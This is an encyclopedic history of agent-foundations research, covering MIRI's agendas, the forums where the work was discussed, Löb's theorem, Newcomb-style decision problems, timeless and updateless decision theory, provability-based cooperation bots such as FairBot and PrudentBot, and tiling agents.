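# Public exchange in the history of agent-foundations theory

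## What agent foundations is and where it was discussed

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what a rational agent is when it is part of its world and can reason about itself. It draws on mathematical logic, probability theory and the philosophy of rational choice. In the usual textbook model, an agent stands outside its environment, receives observations through one channel, acts through another, and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No physical agent fits this model. A person or a computer program is smaller than the world around it and made of the same matter. It may meet copies of itself or others who can predict its actions, and it may be able to rewrite its own reasoning. Researchers try to work out how such an agent should reason and make decisions.

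The main center for agent foundations until 2024 was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 under another name, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's researchers took up the subject because they expected machines to overtake human reasoning one day and wanted to know what it would take for such a machine to keep pursuing the goals its makers intended. MIRI's 2018 research update described the aim as "deconfusion", which means making a subject clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. The update gives the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student of twenty today, because the student can learn concepts that later mathematicians worked out. The researchers did not expect the theory to serve as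 a blueprint for building an intelligent machine.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its first research agenda on 23 December 2014, with six supporting papers. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the agenda and first called it "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the words "agent foundations" were added to the title only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda, which covered machine learning.

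Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain their goal in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* with an example from chess. Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836 about a supposed chess automaton, argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could run it, but programmers now knew what their practical methods were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an ideal for general intelligence.

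MIRI's technical research agenda was limited to problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, that bore on safety in particular, and that would be risky to hand over to a clever machine. Most of these concern how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all. "Naturalized induction" is the problem of how an agent can learn about its environment when that environment also computes the agent. "Ontology identification" is the problem of finding what a goal refers to in the agent's model of the world, such as finding diamonds in a model of quantum physics. The decision theory problems include counterfactuals, since a deterministic agent will take exactly one action and it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that one has not had time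 to work out. "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a successor smarter than oneself, whose moves one cannot work out in advance. The last two topics are corrigibility (how to design an agent that has no incentive to resist correction) and value learning (how an agent could learn what people want). In 2018 MIRI researchers reorganized much of this material into the four problems of embedded agency.

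Readers disputed the premise early on. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a thread on the group blog LessWrong, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of machine safety before advanced machines existed, and thought that safety and capability had to develop together. In 2015, under *New forum for MIRI research*, another LessWrong reader argued that the first real general intelligences would probably be a patchwork of special-purpose techniques, so proofs about ideal agents with unlimited computing power might have no bearing on them. Someone who worked for MIRI replied that the unlimited case is easier, that it is hard to say much about the limited case without some progress on the unlimited one, and that Turing had laid out the basics of computer science before general computers existed. The critic answered that Charles Babbage had designed such machines nearly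 a century before Turing. Shannon's chess player is a case where the ideal came first and helped. The two disagreed about whether general intelligence is like chess in this respect, and the thread did not settle it.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

The logic behind Vingean reflection needs only a little notation. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers, and then "there is a proof of P in PA" is itself a statement about numbers. Logicians write it □P. Three facts about the box do nearly all the work:

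1. If P has a proof in PA, then so does □P.
2. □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) has a proof in PA.
3. □P → □□P has a proof in PA.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that, if PA is consistent, ¬□⊥ has no proof in PA.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is a stronger result of the same family. One might expect PA to contain a proof of □P → P for every P, since this only amounts to "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it does not: *if □P → P has a proof in PA, then P itself already has one.*

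The proof uses Gödel's method of self-reference to construct a sentence L for which PA contains a proof of L ↔ (□L → P). Informally, L means "if I am provable, then P". Suppose □P → P has a proof. From L → (□L → P), facts 1 and 2 give □L → (□□L → □P). By fact 3, □L → □□L, so □L → □P. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so L has a proof. By fact 1, □L also has a proof, and □L and □L → P together give P. Replacing P with ⊥ gives Gödel's theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥.

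An agent that acts only on what it can prove in PA might consider building a successor that follows the same rule. As Soares and Fallenstein roughly put it, the agent would naturally reason that the successor thinks as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's is therefore sound too. For this the agent needs □P → P for sentences that the successor may prove later and that the agent has not yet proved. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein concede that it may look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical agents will have to reason with probabilities, but they reply that many of the same difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics.

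### Newcomb's problem

The agenda's questions about decisions go back to a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes. The opaque box contains the million only if the predictor had predicted that the player would take that box alone.

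Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of judging an act by what it is evidence for. It ranks each act *a* by the sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where U is the value of the outcome and P(*o* | *a*) its probability given that the player does *a*:

- opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it causes. It replaces P(*o* | *a*) with the probability of *o* if one intervened to bring *a* about. Nothing the player does now can alter what is in the box, so the probability *q* that it holds the million is the same for either choice. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, so CDT recommends both boxes whatever *q* is.

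Defenders of CDT hold that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem gains an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor has done, and that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Their opponents reply that the people who take one box are the ones who leave with the million. EDT faces a different objection. If a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, then on the usual reading EDT implies that one should not smoke, even though giving up smoking has no effect on the gene.

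A program can meet an exact copy of itself, which makes predictors of this sort less far-fetched than they may sound for human players. Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against a perfect copy, causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, even though the two moves cannot differ. If one copy cooperates, the other clearly does too, but it is harder to say what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts, or a program that does the same thing only 98% of the time.

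### Logical uncertainty

The definition of π determines whether its 10^100th decimal digit is a 7, but no experiment would help us find out, and no computer could come close to calculating the digit by any known method. A sensible person would give the claim that it is a 7 a probability of one in ten and bet accordingly.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow an answer of one tenth. It gives probability 1 to whatever follows from logic and the accepted axioms. If the digit is a 7, the claim follows from the axioms of arithmetic and must get 1; if it is not, the negation follows and the claim must get 0. The theory therefore describes a logically omniscient reasoner. This is harmless for most scientific purposes, but it causes problems when the thing to predict is itself a piece of reasoning, such as the output of a program, the behaviour of a successor, or one's own next decision. Soares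 and Fallenstein think that almost all practical reasoning is of this kind.

Logicians had studied probabilities for sentences of arithmetic since the 1950s and 1960s. A natural approach is for the reasoner to consider "impossible possibilities", such as worlds in which a digit it hasn't computed is a 3 or an 8, and to rule out each world when it finds a contradiction. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory way to set the starting probabilities, and thought it unclear even which properties they should have.

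### A few dozen people

MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff of Google. MIRI (2013) named eight more people for the second, in April. Together with MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which records later meetings, it lists 35 different people for the seven workshops up to May 2014. Yudkowsky is the only one listed for all seven, and the only one whose affiliation is given as MIRI. The others were mostly graduate students, academics and programmers, including the mathematical physicist John Baez and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran.

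In 2015 MIRI held six introductory workshops for newcomers, each with nine to eleven people. The same four MIRI researchers attended all six. At the November 2016 workshop, six of the thirteen participants worked for MIRI, and most of those six had first come as outsiders. Because MIRI hired from such a small circle, each hire removed one of the field's few independent readers.

### The venues

LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, was the first open venue. Anyone could read it, and anyone with an account could comment. Some regulars also had a closed mailing list, decision-theory-workshop. Others on the site were curious about the list, so in *Example decision theory problem* a member shared one of its puzzles, which Gary Drescher had proposed in April 2010. By May 2014, little technical discussion was left on LessWrong. In *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*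 ("friendly AI", an older name for the subject), the founder of the new group gave this as one reason for starting it.

The same month, MIRI (2014) announced MIRIx, a programme that paid the expenses of people who ran their own workshops. A session could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI papers over snacks. MIRI hoped to find people to invite to its main workshops and people to hire. It eventually listed fifteen local groups, including ones in Kagoshima and Zagreb. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a February meeting where four people went through three papers. The recruiting worked in the case of Sam Eisenstat, who came to a MIRI workshop that May and was still coming in 2017.

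On 18 March 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, at agentfoundations.org, to the public. It had been in private use for several months, which may be why the *Timeline* lists it under 2014. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) highlighted eight articles by six authors. Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI wrote in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from LessWrong. MIRI wanted a separate site partly out of embarrassment, because academics it sent to LessWrong wondered why the decision theory appeared next to posts on cryonics and Harry Potter. LaVictoire's first draft of the rules excluded anything that could not yet be usefully formalised. LessWrong readers objected that this would shut out the work of finding a formalisation, and the wording changed to exclude "non-technical philosophizing"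 instead.

The AI Alignment Forum replaced that site and took over its content. It opened in beta on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, and Habryka (2018) announced the full launch on 29 October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. Its scope was wider because its builders wanted researchers from different schools of thought to talk to one another. Only members could post there, but every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote good comments to the forum. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* called this a "semi-private forum", and one reader immediately complained that it displayed a status ranking. Nearly three years later, *Welcome & FAQ!* reported that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments on all of alignment, not only agent foundations.

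Some work also went to journals and conferences. In 2014 MIRI reported that a workshop at AAAI-14, a large academic conference on artificial intelligence, had accepted a paper on program equilibrium. Participants at the April 2013 workshop had advanced this line of work.

### Degrees of openness

These venues differ in who can read a result and also in who can answer it.

| Form | Who can read it | Who can answer it |
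|---|---|---|
| Internal note, the fate of most MIRI results under its nondisclosure policy of 2018 | Colleagues | Colleagues |
| Closed mailing list or workshop | Members and invited guests | The same people |
| Alignment Forum post | Anyone | Members on the forum, anyone on LessWrong |
| LessWrong post | Anyone | Anyone with an account |
| Technical report | Anyone | Nobody on the page itself; MIRI sent readers to LessWrong |
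| Refereed paper | Anyone with access to the journal or proceedings | Referees beforehand, other authors afterwards |

Making work public does not guarantee that people will read it. Eisenstat's report was open to anyone, but its page shows ten views. Unlike a paper sent to a referee, a post has no reader who has agreed to read it, so it depends on whoever happens to be interested.

Fallenstein (2013) admitted in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that results from MIRI's early workshops took a long time to appear even as drafts. Because of this delay, participants in the December 2013 workshop tried writing up their results while they were still there. The workshop ended on the 20th, and seven reports were public by the 31st. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) directed readers to Fallenstein's post to discuss them. The 2014 agenda was open to comment on LessWrong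 from the start, but in July 2016 the printed version was still forthcoming in an anthology that Springer had scheduled for 2017.

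## Decision theory on LessWrong, 2009-2014

### Timeless decision theory

In the summer of 2009 Yudkowsky told LessWrong readers that he had a decision theory that handled Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a similar reasoner, and Parfit's hitchhiker. In the last of these, a driver finds a stranger dying of thirst in the desert and will take him to town only if the stranger is going to pay $100 on arrival. A stranger who reasons causally knows that he will have no reason to pay once he is in town. The driver, who is very good at reading faces, sees this and leaves him in the desert. Yudkowsky called his solution timeless decision theory (TDT) but did not explain it. He said that doing so would take a long series of posts, which was not his priority unless someone let him write it as a PhD thesis. He did ask for help with the problems TDT did not solve. One reader compared this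 to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before he had published general relativity.

Wei Dai, a programmer who had been writing on mailing lists since the 1990s, decided not to wait. On 13 August 2009 he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the site with some of his own. Yudkowsky congratulated him on finding the key insight, which Yudkowsky had held back partly for the thesis and partly as a test for would-be researchers. Dai replied that an earlier hint would have saved people a lot of guessing. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-read person could rebuild the theory.

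Yudkowsky's main example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer who knows exactly how both machines work, but has not done the multiplication, learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088 and can conclude at once that the one on Venus shows the same. No signal has passed between the calculators. The observer already knew everything about their physical starting states but did not know the product. Yudkowsky therefore adds the unknown product to the causal diagram as its own node, with an arrow to each display.

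A decision is also the result of a computation, so it gets a node too. A TDT agent chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ over outcomes *o* of U(*o*) × P(*o* if this computation outputs *a*),

where one finds the probability by setting the node to *a* and following the arrows. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the node both to the player's hand and to the predictor's forecast. Setting it to "one box" therefore changes what is probably in the opaque box, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking case no arrow runs from the decision to the gene, so the agent smokes. TDT thus agrees with EDT about the boxes and with CDT about the cigarettes. Drawing the diagram is the hard part. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general method for computations that depend on one another or that resemble one another only partly.

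A commenter soon described a game in which TDT does worse than CDT. A powerful being called Omega runs a prisoner's dilemma tournament with some TDT programs and one program that the player submits. Two programs that cooperate get 5 each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each of Omega's programs has an even chance of meeting another TDT program or the player's. If the player submits a CDT program, a TDT program expects 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program then gets 6, where a TDT program would have got 5. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed success only for problems where the payoff depends on what an agent decides and not on which algorithm it uses. He also asked what would happen if the TDT programs resolved to defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program. The player would then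 gain nothing by submitting one, but Yudkowsky had no theory of who gets to make such a threat first.

The full paper came out in 2010. In *Open Thread September, Part 3*, one reader complained that the paper was 111 pages long and that he had to skim to section 14 to find the decision procedure.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Vladimir Nesov had already posted one of the problems that Yudkowsky could not solve, *Counterfactual Mugging*, to the site on 19 March 2009. Omega, who predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the player for $100. On heads it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The question is whether the player should pay once the coin has come up tails.

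Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that CDT and EDT both refuse at that point, though both would have agreed beforehand to pay. TDT also refuses, because the agent takes into account that the coin fell tails before it weighs its options. Nesov's post drew 299 comments. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* called it the biggest hornet's nest its author had seen on the site. He said that he would pay, but wanted to know where the two probabilities of 0.5 came from. That matters because someone who has seen the coin no longer thinks that heads has a chance of one half.

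Dai's theory, which LessWrong readers came to call updateless decision theory (UDT), keeps the original probabilities. He imagines the agent as a program S that receives an input X, which holds all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The world is a program too, or a set of programs, and S runs somewhere inside it. For each possible Y the agent asks how the world programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it picks the Y that maximises

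Σ over histories *E* of P_Y(*E*) × U(*E*).

P_Y(*E*) is the probability of history *E* given that S returns Y on X. The agent never discards the histories that X seems to rule out. In counterfactual mugging, the world program calls S on the tails branch and a predictor of S on the heads branch. Answering "pay" on tails lowers the balance by $100 on the tails branch and raises it by $10,000 on the heads branch, and each branch still has a weight of one half. The later post *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts the idea more plainly: an agent should act as if it were all of its copies at once.

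Yudkowsky at first missed this part of the post and told Dai that counterfactual mugging remained open. After reading it, he said that Dai might have solved one of his problems, but that the solution required giving up a lot, even by his standards. Suppose that if a coin lands tails, a person wakes up in a red room, and if it lands heads, one copy of him wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green ones. An updateless agent in a red room acts as if heads and tails were still equally likely, even though waking up there might seem to be strong evidence for tails.

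Commenters also sorted out who had thought of what. Yudkowsky credited counterfactual mugging to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, but Dai corrected him, saying that both the puzzle and the no-update answer were Nesov's. Drescher then joined the thread, pointed to a similar case in his book, and said that Nesov's version was clearer. Another commenter wrote that he and a colleague had noticed the same decision rule about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not written it up properly because it did not explain how to reason about unknown mathematical facts and so did not seem central. Dai remembered posting something like it to a mailing list in 2001 and assuming nobody would be able to use it. The idea had come up several times, but these people compared notes only when Dai wrote a post that others could follow.

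Academic philosophers had also come close to it. The *Timeline of decision theory* quotes a paper that credits David Gauthier with arguing in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and Christopher Meacham with proposing in 2010 a procedure similar to Dai's.

### A bug, and a puzzle on a private list

Dai found a fault in his own theory and published the correction in February 2010. Suppose that Omega copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must say A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if their answers differ. To the copy that sees 1, A and B seem equally good. Both seem worth nothing if it assumes that the other copy will give the same answer, and both seem worth $10 if it assumes that the other will give the opposite answer. Two copies that break this tie in the same way will give the same answer and get nothing.

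In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent first chooses a complete table of answers, such as "A on 1, B on 2", and then looks up the entry for its own input. McAllister (2011) formalized this in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*), where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of history *E* if the agent implements *f*. It finds the best mapping *f*\* once, without looking at any input, and then returns *f*\*(X) for any input X.

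The next difficulty came from a puzzle that Drescher sent to the closed decision-theory-workshop mailing list in April 2010. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons in general terms about how such agents decide, without simulating the agent, but the agent can simulate the predictor in full. The agent does so, learns the prediction with certainty, and takes both boxes because its choice no longer seems to affect the prediction. The predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have done better. UDT1.1 does not help, because the harmful knowledge comes from the agent's own calculations rather than from any input.

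This puzzle first appeared outside the list in May 2011, thirteen months later, when Vladimir Slepnev posted it. Dai's proposed remedy was UDT2, in which, roughly, the agent settles how it will decide before it has calculated too much. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai put this to the list in 2011, and the first public description it gives is Slepnev's, from September 2013. Outsiders had found problems in TDT within days of reading about it, but for about two years they had no public description of UDT2 to examine.

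### Agents that search for proofs

In the comments on Dai's original post, he and Yudkowsky argued at length about cooperation. Dai thought that a designer who secretly added the exception "defect in the prisoner's dilemma" to a TDT program would beat all the designers who did not. Yudkowsky replied that if this were clever, other TDT programs would expect it and defect as well. Neither could say exactly what "expect" meant here. Dai eventually conceded that Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, might be right that they would need formal mathematics to settle the question.

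Slepnev's formal version appeared on LessWrong in August 2010, in a post about what it means to say that an agent "could" do something. He had first sent it as an email to the private list and reposted it at readers' request. A year earlier, in the comment that Yudkowsky answered in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher had suggested that an agent should pick the action that implies the best set of facts. Slepnev took "implies" to mean provable implication. The world is a program U() that returns a payoff, and the agent is a program A() that U calls. The agent knows the source code of both programs, looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*", and takes the action with the best payoff. This reproduces one-boxing without a causal diagram, since a predictor is just another place in U where A's output appears.

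The trouble is the word "if". In logic a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so if the agent does not in fact take an action, it is true that taking it yields any payoff one likes. The five-and-ten problem is the simplest case. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and U returns 5 or 10 accordingly. Suppose that the agent acts on the first sentence it can prove that assigns a payoff to each action, and that it comes across a proof of this one:

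S: if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0.

The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10. The proof contains no error, but it leads the agent to make a foolish choice.

Such a proof can follow from how the agent's search is set up. Suppose the search would reach a proof of S before any rival proof. Then PA can prove that if S is provable, the agent takes $5, and so S is true. This is □S → S, so by Löb's theorem S is provable in PA.

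Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs like this are a problem for UDT. Nesov and Patrick LaVictoire asked for a precise example, and in March 2012 Slepnev posted one in which a malicious search procedure feeds the agent a valid but harmful proof.

The simplest of several possible repairs is for the agent to gather all the proofs it can find up to some length and take the action with the highest proven payoff. "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" has a very short proof, so the highest proven payoff is at least $10. If the axioms are sound, the agent receives that payoff when it takes the action. This works for the two banknotes, but it doesn't protect the agent in a complicated world where the proof of an action's real payoff is too long to find.

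Slepnev and Nesov suggested a bolder rule, which became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take a particular action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Suppose there were a proof of S. The source code of U also yields a proof that taking $10 pays $10 and not $0, so the two proofs together would show that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take it, and S would be false. A sound system therefore contains no proof of S. No real program can check all possible proofs, so Slepnev's model gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. An agent without one has to limit its proof searches, and must search further for proofs about its own action than for proofs about payoffs.

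A third option is for the agent to act at random occasionally, so that it can never be certain that it won't take the $10. But a predictor may treat a random choice differently from a deliberate one, and then the agent draws wrong conclusions from the results about what deliberate choices lead to.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

Proof search also gave an answer to a question that Yudkowsky had left open in 2009. He wanted an agent in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate only with an opponent that would cooperate if the agent did and defect if it didn't. If the opponent follows the same rule, each decision depends on how the other depends on it, without end. In another post from the summer of 2010, Slepnev considered two programs that have access to each other's source code. Each searches for a proof that both will return the same answer, and cooperates if it finds one. Slepnev used Löb's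 theorem to show that both programs cooperate.

The cleanest version is a program called FairBot. It cooperates with an opponent if PA contains a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. One might think that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, or that mutual defection was just as consistent an outcome as mutual cooperation. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definition of the program, C is true exactly when C has a proof:

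C ↔ □C.

The statement □C → C (if C is provable, then C is true) is itself provable, so C is provable by Löb's theorem. The two FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots need not share the same source code to cooperate. Let A stand for "the first cooperates", B for "the second cooperates", and □ for "PA proves that", so that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. A proof of A ∧ B would contain a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B. FairBot is also safe from exploitation if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will.

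FairBot improves on earlier academic work. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced "program equilibrium", in which players submit programs that can read one another and no player can gain by submitting a different one. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. He proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what he could guarantee himself alone. But a single extra space in one of the programs prevents cooperation. FairBot avoids this problem because its choice depends on what its opponent does, not on how the opponent's program is written.

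FairBot still has a weakness, because it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect. At MIRI's April 2013 workshop the participants worked on something better. LaVictoire announced the resulting preprint on LessWrong that June: *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. He said that it had grown out of ideas on decision theory that people had discussed on the site. Its main character is PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X on two conditions:

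1. PA contains a proof that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent contains a proof that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only because of the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency. Only the first condition is then left, and the argument that two FairBots cooperate also applies to PrudentBot and FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason.

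The paper treats both programs as "modal agents", whose behaviour is given by a formula of provability logic in which every reference to the opponent's actions is inside a provability operator. For any two modal agents, one can calculate in a finite number of steps which of them cooperate, without searching through proofs. No modal agent does best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore does well against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot each end up in mutual defection with it.

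### Agents with limited resources

FairBot as described must determine whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates, which no computer can do in general. A practical FairBot would check only proofs of up to *k* symbols and defect if it found none. Two of these would not obviously cooperate. If a proof that one cooperates had to trace every step of its search, that proof would be far longer than *k*.

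Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots with bounded proof searches cooperate as long as their limits on proof length are large enough, even if the limits differ. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and *f*(*k*) a limit on proof length that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem says that if there is a proof that □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all large *k*, there is also a proof that *p*(*k*) holds for all large *k*. The logarithm appears because writing down *k* takes only about log *k* digits, so the two programs can reason about a long search by referring to its limit, without carrying it out.

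Critch wrote up this result while at MIRI and released a preprint in 2016. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019, and MIRI announced it at the end of 2020 in a notice it called "belated". Anyone could read the preprint in the meantime, so the delay affected the result's academic standing more than its availability.

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a surprising result about a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. This program seems more generous than FairBot, but when it plays against a copy of itself, both defect. To see why, let D be the sentence "this program defects against its copy". Then D ↔ □D, and D follows by Löb's theorem.

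James Payor found a simpler argument for cooperation, which Critch presented on LessWrong in 2023. Suppose that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* has a proof. Since *x* always implies □*x* → *x*, we get □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), and therefore □*x* → *x*. Since □*x* → *x* now has a proof, so does □(□*x* → *x*), and *x* follows. The argument needs no self-referential sentence, unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem. If *x* is "everyone in the group cooperates" and each member cooperates when it can prove □*x* → *x*, the whole group cooperates, whatever its size.

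Others have let the programs simulate one another instead of using proofs. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This small chance of cooperating outright stops the simulations from going on forever. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended this to more than two players. Simulation can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can, but only if the simulating programs share a source of random numbers.

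### Wei Dai on forums as a way of doing research

Dai never turned UDT into an academic paper. In the 2009 thread he said that academic decision theorists might be able to help, but that he had neither the skill nor the patience to write papers. He had once submitted a cryptography paper to a conference, which rejected it with comments that made no sense to him. Almost all the venues in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* are mailing lists and forums, from Cypherpunks in 1994 to LessWrong.

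He later defended this as a method. In a 2017 post he argued that open discussion filters ideas better than peer review before publication, because every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, and only one needs to notice something promising and point it out to others. He added that people who make careless criticisms do so in public, under names that others will remember. In 2019 he wrote that his best ideas had come from taking part in forums, although he was embarrassed to tell people that his work as an independent researcher was mostly commenting on other people's posts. He said it felt more like play than work, so he rarely had to force himself to do it.

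The history of UDT partly supports Dai's view. Within days of his post, Yudkowsky, who had been working privately on a similar theory, had replied, someone who had written a relevant book had joined the discussion, and the commenters had worked out who deserved credit for the no-update idea. Whether others would do as well is harder to know, since Dai was unusually good at working this way and people with other temperaments may need the pressure of writing a paper. Forums also do little to make people write clearly. Nesov had published the no-update idea before Dai, in a comment that few people understood. Dai advised him to write longer posts, because a reader "almost has to have the same idea already" to follow him.

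## The Löbian obstacle in drafts, workshops and replies, 2012-2021

Work on the Löbian obstacle took place mostly in week-long workshops, unlike updateless decision theory, which came out of comment threads. The handful of people at each workshop then posted drafts and asked LessWrong readers to look for mistakes.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

Let T be a theory that contains PA, and let G be the agent's goal, for instance that nobody comes to harm. The agent performs an act only if it finds a proof in T that the act leads to G. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. Let *c* be any act the successor might perform, and let □P mean that T contains a proof of P.

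1. The agent knows the successor's code, so it knows that if the successor does *c*, then □(*c* → G).
2. It needs to know that if the successor does *c*, then G.
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it needs □(*c* → G) → (*c* → G).

Löb's theorem blocks line 3 unless T already contains a proof of *c* → G. The agent could look for such a proof for each act separately, but it would then have to foresee everything the successor might do, and there would be little point in building a successor smarter than itself. A designer also cannot add line 3 to T as an axiom for every act, because T would then prove that every act, including poisoning the water supply, leads to G.

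The agent can, however, trust a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA plus every sentence of the form "if PA proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor of this kind. Starting with a stronger theory can make the chain longer, but it still ends, even if the theories are numbered with infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

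### The 2013 draft

At first the main public sources on the obstacle were a short conference talk by Yudkowsky and a LessWrong post in which Fallenstein explained the problem and suggested a way around it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff then worked out a fuller account, which they refined with Bárász and Christiano at the November 2012 workshop and refined again at the April 2013 workshop. The draft appeared that June and was announced in a LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. It was about 20,000 words long, and nobody had reviewed it. Yudkowsky warned that it might contain mathematical errors and asked readers to report them in the comments.

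A tiling agent approves the building of successors that are similar to itself and share its goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky wanted such agents to rely on proofs because small risks add up. If each change to an agent's code has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the chance of at least one failure in a million changes is about 63%. Statistical tests leave some such risk at every step, while a proof leaves none as long as its axioms are true. Yudkowsky thought proofs might suit changes to code in particular, because the inside of a computer chip is highly predictable.

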